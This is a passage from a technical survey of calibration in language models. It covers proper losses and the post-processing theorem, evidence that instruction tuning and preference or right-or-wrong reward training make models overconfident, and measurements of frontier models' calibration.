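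A difference in ECE needs a margin of error. Kim and Kang use a paired bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, compute both scores on the same draw, and repeat this many times to see how much the difference varies. Pairing matters because some draws contain harder questions, which affects both scores. They call one readout better only when the 95% interval of the difference excludes zero. The same test can compare a model before and after smoothness training, as long as the questions, prompts and bins stay the same.

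## Why do base language models tend to be calibrated?

Base language models are often well calibrated even though calibration is not an explicit training goal. The usual explanation is that developers train them to minimise log loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match real frequencies. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because real models never reach the lowest possible loss, and log loss applies to individual tokens rather than the whole answers users care about.

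### What researchers have found in base models

The early evidence was mixed. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that T5, a Google model that did well on question answering, assigned poorly calibrated probabilities to candidate answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

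OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows in a calibration plot that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions (reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The model looks less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, although its average exam score barely changed (73.7% before and 74.0% after).

All of these models are now old, and only T5's weights are public. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer open base models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The last three columns give the ECE for each readout:

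| Base model | Accuracy | Option probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 |

Option probabilities are fairly well calibrated in every model, though the calibration errors are probably lower than top-answer ECE would be because they cover all four options. The larger Llama and Qwen models are slightly better calibrated than the smaller ones, but the larger Gemma is worse. The percentages that models state as their confidence are poorly calibrated throughout, so the claim that base models are calibrated applies only to the probabilities they assign to answers.

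### Log loss is lowest for honest probabilities

Suppose that after a certain kind of question, the next word in the training text is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If a model gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its average log loss is

$$L(p)=-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

If an outcome occurs 70% of the time and the model assigns it probability $p$, the expected log loss is $-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$. The loss is 0.611 at $p=0.7$. It rises to 0.693 if the model is underconfident at 0.5, to 0.765 if it is overconfident at 0.9, and to 1.389 at 0.99. The slope, $-0.7/p+0.3/(1-p)$, is zero only at 0.7, so any other probability gives a higher average loss.

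Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probability always minimises its average. Squared error is also proper, but the absolute difference between probability and outcome is not. In the same example its average is $0.7(1-p)+0.3p$, or $0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$. A model trained on that loss would learn to be certain of "yes" and would be wrong 30% of the time.

If a model's probabilities could be set independently for every context, minimising log loss would make it perfectly calibrated. But a real model has to use the same limited set of weights for every context, so minimising a proper loss such as log loss doesn't guarantee calibration.

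*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half of the cases have label 0 and are spread evenly between $x=-3$ and $x=1$. The other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between $x=-1$ and $x=3$. Both labels are equally common between $-1$ and 1, so the correct probability there is 0.5. The curve can't stay flat over that range and then jump, so even with unlimited data, the best-fitting curve gives about 0.76 at $x=0.8$ instead of 0.5.

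### The post-processing theorem

The logistic curve's miscalibration would be easy to repair, because someone who saw only its outputs could lower the loss by replacing 0.76 with a value nearer 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss much.

Let $f$ be the model's probability for an event and $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adjustment replaces $f$ with $f+\eta(f)$, where the correction $\eta$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so nearby probabilities get similar corrections. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in average squared error that any such adjustment can achieve. With smCE for smooth calibration error, the theorem is

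$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}$$

The proof starts by expanding the squared error after the adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f-\eta(f))^2]=\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\eta(f)]+\mathbb{E}[\eta(f)^2]$$

Smooth calibration error is the largest value that $\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\eta(f)]$ can take, and the last term is never negative. The prediction error can therefore fall by at most twice the smooth calibration error, which proves the right-hand inequality.

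For the left-hand one, the correction is $\beta w$, where $\beta$ is the smooth calibration error and $w$ is the test function that gives it. The middle term then lowers the squared error by $2\beta^2$, and the last term adds back at most $\beta^2$ because $w$ lies between −1 and 1, so the net reduction is at least $\beta^2$. If a corrected value falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest endpoint reduces the error further.

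For example, a model that always gives 0.9 confidence and is right 69% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.21. Subtracting 0.21 from every confidence lowers its squared error by 0.21², or 0.044, which is the minimum in the theorem.

Because the bound uses the square of the smooth calibration error, a model can have a small gap in the loss and still be noticeably miscalibrated. A gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss, with the adjustments applied to the logit. In that case, a gap of 0.02 gives the same guarantee.

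### What the theorem assumes about training

The theorem holds for any predictor, so explaining why language models are calibrated requires assuming that training has already made every simple adjustment that would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues think this is plausible for deep networks. A few extra layers can compute a Lipschitz adjustment, so if one would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should find it. This argument does not apply to logistic regression, which has no such layers. The researchers call this reasoning informal, and they call their version of it for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, speculative.

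This explanation also requires the training loss to be close to the loss on new data. Older image classifiers were often overconfident, and Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to training on small datasets until the networks fitted them almost perfectly, which made the training loss very different from the loss on new images. Large language models typically see most of their training text only once, so the two losses stay close. If this explanation is right, a base model trained for many passes over a small collection of text could lose its calibration.

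Błasiok and colleagues also prove a guarantee for one idealised kind of training, which minimises the loss plus a penalty on the model's complexity. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, object that this guarantee requires the loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute, and a penalty that doesn't correspond to any standard method. They prove a version for finite data and a standard penalty. But both proofs assume that adjusting a model always gives another model of the same class, and Fujisawa and Futami show that this assumption fails for several common classes. Neither paper proves that a transformer trained in the usual way will be calibrated.

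### From tokens to whole answers

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, so a model calibrated on tokens is also calibrated on answers. Open questions are harder because an answer such as "Paris" can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how calibration could extend to meanings. They measure the model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that have the most common meaning. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the samples.

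Suppose instead that it is right on only 60% of those questions. Lowering the probability of every wording of the favoured answer, so that their total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, would reduce the log loss by about 0.023 per question:

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, as Błasiok and colleagues do, that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy to learn.

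Whether this improvement is easy to learn is less obvious, because a language model chooses one token at a time and can't directly adjust the probability of a meaning. In the example, every wording of "Paris" needs its probability multiplied by 0.643 before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Let $g(t)$ be the probability that the answer will turn out to mean Paris if the next token is $t$. The adjusted probability of that token is then

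$$p_{\text{new}}(t)\;\propto\;p(t)\,\bigl(1-0.357\,g(t)\bigr)$$

If the first token is "Paris", $g$ is 1 and the multiplier is 0.643. If it is "It", which reveals nothing about the city, $g$ is still 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. For "Rome" the multiplier is 1. The model therefore needs to estimate which answer it will give before writing it, but not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit can make the adjustment if these estimates are available, but they don't prove that training would find this circuit.

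This implies that base models should be calibrated over meanings when they can predict their own answers from the question alone, but may not be when they have to work an answer out. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including instruction-tuned versions. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, with five worked examples in each prompt and 50 sampled answers per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence.

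Another experiment tested the mechanism itself, using base versions of Qwen2.5 in five sizes and three answer styles on grade-school math problems. For each combination, a small add-on was trained to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the original model was also well calibrated. This supports the theory, but only 15 combinations were tested, and most of those with poor results involved written-out reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning on calibration could produce the same pattern.

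*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that, for recurrent networks, minimising next-token loss can produce models whose next several tokens are statistically indistinguishable from real text.

### A calibrated base model still makes errors

Kalai and colleagues apply a similar argument to whole texts, and use it to explain why models state falsehoods. Take the set of texts to which a model assigns more than a certain probability. Suppose 50% of the model's own output falls in this set but only 40% of real text does. The difference, 0.1, is their measure of miscalibration, $\delta$. Now multiply the probability of every text in the set by $s$ and rescale the total to 1. The log loss changes by

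$$-0.4\ln s+\ln\bigl(1+0.5(s-1)\bigr)$$

The slope of the loss at $s=1$ is $\delta = 0.5 - 0.4$, so reducing $s$ slightly lowers the loss. If a model can approximate this rescaling, training it to a local minimum should therefore bring $\delta$ close to zero.

This property is much weaker than a low ECE because it concerns a single probability threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would also satisfy it. Even so, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model with a small $\delta$ must produce errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

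A model with no information about someone's birthday can be calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1/365, but any date it generates is almost certainly wrong. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but it would not match the distribution of its training text. A calibrated base model's probabilities reflect its error rate, but someone who reads only the generated date doesn't see them.

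### Where the tendency fails

The clearest exception to calibration in base models is when they write out their reasoning. When Nakkiran and colleagues asked them to reason before answering mathematics problems, the models became underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. The same models were calibrated when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself didn't cause the underconfidence.

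The evidence on small models depends on how confidence is measured. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for sampled answers, and even most models below 1 billion parameters were well calibrated. One exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had a high calibration error when it answered mathematics problems in full sentences. The add-on also predicted that model's answers poorly, as expected from the theory.

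The theory doesn't cover stated percentages. Log loss pushes the probability of writing "90%" towards how often "90%" would come next in similar text, which may be unrelated to how often the model's own answers are right. This may be why stated percentages did so badly in the table above.

Log loss also measures agreement with text rather than with the truth. If people usually repeat a misconception, a model can match the text and be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they didn't test it. Kadavath and colleagues did, and found their models well calibrated on it when the prompt included lettered answer options. The problem may be smaller when the prompt contains the correct answer.

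Finally, calibration deteriorates over long stretches of generated text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed this in models including GPT-2 by tracking the entropy of each new word, a measure of how uncertain the model is about it. In a calibrated model, the average entropy should equal the log loss on human text, but in these models it rose as the text grew longer. The likely cause is that models are pretrained on human-written contexts but generate text by continuing their own output, where one odd token can create an unfamiliar context that leads to more odd tokens.

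*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same drift in 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters, and larger models were only slightly better on prose. In the newer model families, doubling the number of parameters reduced the error by roughly 9% on encyclopedia articles and stories and about 22% on code.

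## Why does instruction tuning make models overconfident?

Instruction tuning usually makes a language model a little more accurate and much more confident, so it ends up overconfident. This is probably because many kinds of post-training favour putting nearly all the probability on one answer, even on questions the model often gets wrong. Researchers have proposed several specific causes but have tested only some of them by changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same. There are exceptions, including some kinds of fine-tuning that make an overconfident model better calibrated.

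### Six base models and their tuned versions

A tuned model differs from its base model in two ways. Its weights have changed, and people normally use it through a chat template, a set of markers that divides the text into the user's turns and the assistant's. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the tuned versions of their six models on MMLU both with the template and without it. The table gives the ECE from option probabilities:

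| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 0.131, and the template added another 0.027. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and the template added another 1.1. Higher accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident model, so the models' confidence must have risen by more than the ECE did.

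The worst case is Gemma 3 4B. With the template it is wrong on 41.9% of the questions, so a model that gave 100% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0.419, almost exactly the figure in the table. This assumes that the ECE covers only the model's top answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but if they had, a model with this accuracy could not have a Brier score above about 0.36, and they report 0.416.

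Average ECE also rose for the other readouts. Between the base models and the tuned models with the template, it went from 0.096 to 0.288 for P(True) and from 0.393 to 0.608 for stated percentages. The template had a less consistent effect than tuning. With P(True), for example, adding the template lowered the ECE of three of the six tuned models.

This comparison shows that post-training as a whole causes most of the overconfidence. It can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because the tuned models went through several kinds of training after the base version.

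### Answers that appear as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn than when it appears in the user's. They placed each of the four options in one turn or the other and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 points with stated percentages and 26.8 points with confidence expressed in words.

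This suggests reducing overconfidence by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. On average, this lowered ECE by 0.098 with P(True), 0.179 with stated percentages and 0.261 with confidence expressed in words. It requires no retraining or access to the weights. It also worked on GPT-5.2, where it lowered ECE by 0.077 to 0.113, and on questions without answer options, including mathematics problems. The benefit varies greatly between models. With stated percentages, ECE fell by 0.347 for Qwen3 30B but by only 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B, and the smaller decrease could be due to chance.

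The fix also leaves much of the overconfidence. Since exactly one option is right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315%, depending on the readout, when the options appeared as the assistant's answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model implicitly treats having generated an answer as evidence for it. The experiment only partly supports that explanation. They wrote all four options into the assistant's turn, including the ones the model would not have chosen, so the effect comes from the answer being in that turn, not from who produced it. For stated percentages, the wording also differed, since one prompt used "your answer" and the other used "the answer". The result is evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the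 user, as the main influence here, because sycophancy would make a model more confident in the user's answers.

### Supervised tuning is enough to raise the error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often gets the blame for overconfidence, but tuning on written examples can cause it without any reinforcement learning. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three base models on two public collections of instructions and responses, OpenHermes and Tulu 3. They then tested them on translated versions of MMLU in 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) and of a harder variant with up to ten options in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX). The figures are ECEs averaged over languages:

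| Model | Benchmark | Base | After OpenHermes | After Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

The researchers did the tuning themselves, so the base and tuned models differ only in the supervised step. That step raised the ECE in ten of the twelve comparisons. The size of the increase depends heavily on the model and the data. On GlobalMMLU, tuning on OpenHermes raised the ECE by 0.266 for Gemma but only 0.012 for Mistral.

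The problem is clearest in Yoruba. The tuning data contained no Yoruba, and tuning did not change the models' accuracy on Yoruba questions, but it made them more confident in their answers. They had learned to answer with more certainty in general.

The exception is Mistral, whose calibration on MMLU-ProX improved slightly. Its probabilities still became more concentrated, but its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.5% with OpenHermes and to 31.2% with Tulu 3, which probably outweighed the extra confidence.

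### Fitting one answer per prompt

One possible cause is the form of the data. In pretraining, similar contexts continue in many different ways, so a model lowers its loss by spreading its probability across those continuations. An instruction dataset usually has one response for each prompt, and developers may train on it several times. Once the model gets the training answers right, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident in them.

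Suppose a model answers all of its training questions correctly but only 80% of new ones, and is equally confident on both. Raising its confidence from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the log loss on the training questions from 0.223 to 0.010, but raises it on new questions from 0.500 to 0.929. Training pushes the model towards 0.99 because only the loss on the training questions affects the weights.

The multilingual experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they do not rule out other causes, since tuning also introduced new topics, formats and styles of text. Huang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they also trained with label smoothing, which softens the single correct label and leaves the data unchanged. The ECE was lower with smoothing in all twelve comparisons. This shows that the hard labels matter, but they may not have caused the overconfidence, since label smoothing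 would lower confidence regardless of what had raised it.

More training does not by itself cause the problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can produce answers in stated proportions, which requires them to spread probability across several answers. Base models were already unreliable at this, and instruction tuning made them worse. In the OLMo 2 family, answers strayed further from the requested proportions after each stage of post-training. But Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary text and code, did about as well as the base model it came from. This experiment measured sampling rather than calibration, so it supports the account only indirectly.

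### Changes inside the network

Another hypothesis is that instruction tuning makes a model's features less diverse, so that different inputs produce more similar representations. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) derives this hypothesis from earlier findings that fine-tuning can reduce feature diversity and from a theorem about classifiers on unfamiliar data, in which the upper bound on the error increases as the features become more redundant.

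Huang and colleagues varied the tuning and measured calibration, but they did not measure the features. Their experiments therefore show that tuning causes overconfidence, but not that it does so by reducing diversity. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because a higher upper bound allows a larger error without requiring one.

*DiCal* (2026) instead compares tuned models with their base versions layer by layer, and attributes overconfidence to drift in both the final probabilities and the intermediate processing. This comparison shows where the models differ, but not which part of the training caused the differences.

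### Preference training that concentrates probability

After supervised tuning, developers often train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then uses it to score the language model's responses.

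Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame "preference collapse". Let $y_w$ be the preferred response to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one. Collapse means that the model's relative preference is stronger than people's:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for a response, and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. For example, if 70% of people prefer one response, the trained model might put 95% of the pair's probability on it. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

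Their four preference-trained models were indeed overconfident, with ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201, but this is a correlation. They used existing models and chose these four partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was fairly well calibrated in their tests. They also didn't vary the amount of collapse while keeping the rest of training fixed, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

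### Ordinary task fine-tuning can go either way

Most experiments on smoothness involve fine-tuning a model on one task with labelled answers, not turning a base model into a chatbot, so it matters whether single-task fine-tuning also causes overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, going through them five times and training only on the correct letter. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets.

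| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Calibration improved greatly in every model. Accuracy rose too little to explain this, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. This fits the argument about log loss, since an overconfident model's errors on the training examples push its confidence down. The result also means that fitting single correct labels several times isn't enough to make a model overconfident.

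Heavier task fine-tuning had the opposite effect. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the questions as well as the answers, accuracy reached about 90%, but calibration was poor. They had to add a penalty on calibration error to bring the ECE down to between 0.047 and 0.099. So the effect of task fine-tuning seems to depend on how overconfident the model was initially and how closely it fits the training data afterward.

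Overfitting complicates any test of a smoothness penalty. If the ordinary fine-tuned model has fitted its data too closely, almost anything that restrains training may lower its ECE. The same penalty might have no effect on a model that was already well calibrated, or might make it underconfident.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

A reward model could also teach overconfidence by giving higher scores to responses that sound confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They made two copies of a response that were identical except for the stated confidence, which was between 7 and 10 in one copy and between 0 and 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was the worse one,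 so the stated confidence must have caused the difference.

Whether this bias makes the language model overconfident is a separate question. Leng and colleagues examined it by training Llama 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for human feedback. In some runs, a share of the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. In one of these runs, they also replaced the reward model with a corrected version that they had trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The results below are for stated confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first:

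| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO with confidence requests, original reward model | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO with confidence requests, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |

The training prompts were the same for the last two rows, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward model. When the models answered directly, the corrected reward model gave a lower ECE than the original on all six tests, for both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With the original reward model, the AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell almost to chance.

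The second row doesn't fit the usual account. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration compared with supervised tuning, but in their own results for Llama 3 8B, it lowered the ECE in nine of twelve comparisons (six tests, each with and without written reasoning). Higher accuracy explains part of this. Another likely reason is that ordinary PPO training didn't include requests for a confidence score, so the reward model had few high scores to reward. The reward model's bias toward high scores therefore seems to do the most harm when training includes such requests. These results cover only stated confidence, so they don't explain why option probabilities become too extreme.

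### Right-or-wrong rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is not proper in the sense that log loss is. Suppose that, on some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

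The reward is highest at $q=1$, not at $q=0.7$, so a model trained on it learns to answer A every time. The share of samples that agree then no longer reflects how often A is right.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further and state that every optimal solution puts all its probability on a single written response. Their proof shows only that such a solution exists. A model that split its probability evenly between two correct responses would also earn full reward. But every optimal solution does put all its probability on correct responses, so keeping some probability on the alternatives never increases the reward.

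Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with right-or-wrong rewards and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They expected accuracy gains to lower the ECE automatically, so they also used a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows that such rewards can worsen existing overconfidence.

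*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows why ECE alone can hide this. In one experiment, training with right-or-wrong rewards raised the accuracy of a tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 16.4% to 61.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Its ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence rose from about 0.95 to almost 1. In that case, ECE fell because the model became more accurate, even though it was now nearly certain of every answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. On other datasets, its accuracy rose by only 3 points and its ECE stayed at 0.48.

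The form of the reward caused much of the remaining calibration error. When the reward also included a calibration term, the model reached almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA with an ECE of only 0.09.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense see a similar incentive in how developers choose between models. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who select training methods by benchmark accuracy will therefore tend to favor methods that produce confident guessing. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it would explain why overconfidence persists even though researchers have known about it for years.

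### Does reasoning before answering help?

Training with right-or-wrong rewards also teaches models to write long chains of reasoning, which may improve calibration even if the rewards themselves harm it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than other tuned models. Qwen3, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, was much better calibrated when it reasoned. Because the weights were the same in both modes, the benefit came from the reasoning itself. Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated when prompted with three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning.

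Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found the opposite. When models judged how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. The best accuracy from reasoning alone was 48.7%, and letting a model search for evidence raised it to 89.3%.

The two findings may be compatible. On a trivia question, reasoning can expose a model's uncertainty or bring up a conflicting fact. Judging what experts think about a particular statement depends more on whether the model was trained on the relevant report. If it wasn't, reasoning may only produce more arguments for its first answer. This explanation is only a guess, since the tasks differ in several other ways.

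### How well calibrated are current frontier models?

The companies behind the leading models do not release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot measure how tuning changed them. They can still measure how well calibrated the finished models are, usually from stated confidence. Results from 2026 range from nearly perfect calibration to extreme overconfidence, depending on the task.

The most widely reported calibration figures come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. It reports calibration error as a root-mean-square error in percentage points, which is at least as large as the ECE on the same bins. When the test came out, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. By August 2025, leaderboard calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89.

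Some of this error came from the test itself, because many questions or official answers were faulty. *HLE-Verified* (2026) gives results for the text-only questions before and after corrections:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
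| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

After the corrections, each model's calibration error fell by about as much as its accuracy rose, as happens when a benchmark has marked confident right answers as wrong. All four models were still very overconfident. They date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer models have since replaced them.

How Scale AI and its partners chose the questions also exaggerates overconfidence. They accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 10% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, and a test containing only the ones it got wrong would make it look 90 points overconfident. This effect is strongest for the models that were used to select the questions and for others that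 make the same mistakes.

How well calibrated a model looks can depend on the test. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models' mean stated confidence with their accuracy at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. Among the models tested in June 2026, the gap reached 29 percentage points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Among those tested in July, it was only 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. A model with a small average gap can still have a large ECE.

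*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models working as agents to find answers. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was hidden among irrelevant material.

Predictions are harder still. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about how future scientific advances would work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ECEs of 0.033 and 0.022 on these, while the other models all had ECEs of 0.2 or above. On questions about whether an advance would be feasible, all the models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.16 to 0.31.

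A model's predictions about its own mathematical ability can also be badly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 9 (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. However, its AUROC was 0.714, so its estimates still helped identify the conjectures it was more likely to resolve. It resolved 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated at 80–89%, compared with 2 of the 42 it rated at 50–59%.

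## Why might smoothness improve calibration, and where does the argument fail?

The basic argument for smoothness is that limiting how fast a model's output can change also limits how fast its confidence can approach 100%. This should help a model whose confidence rises more steeply than the evidence justifies. But the same limit makes a model underconfident when the true probabilities change quickly, and it doesn't make confidence fall when accuracy falls.

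### A limit on confidence near the decision boundary

The decision boundary of a classifier with two labels is the set of inputs where both labels have a probability of 0.5, so the gap between their logits is zero. If the gap can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an input at distance $d$ from the boundary has a gap of at most $Ld$ and a confidence of at most $\mathrm{sigmoid}(Ld)$. With $L=1$ and $d=1$, the confidence is at most 0.73.

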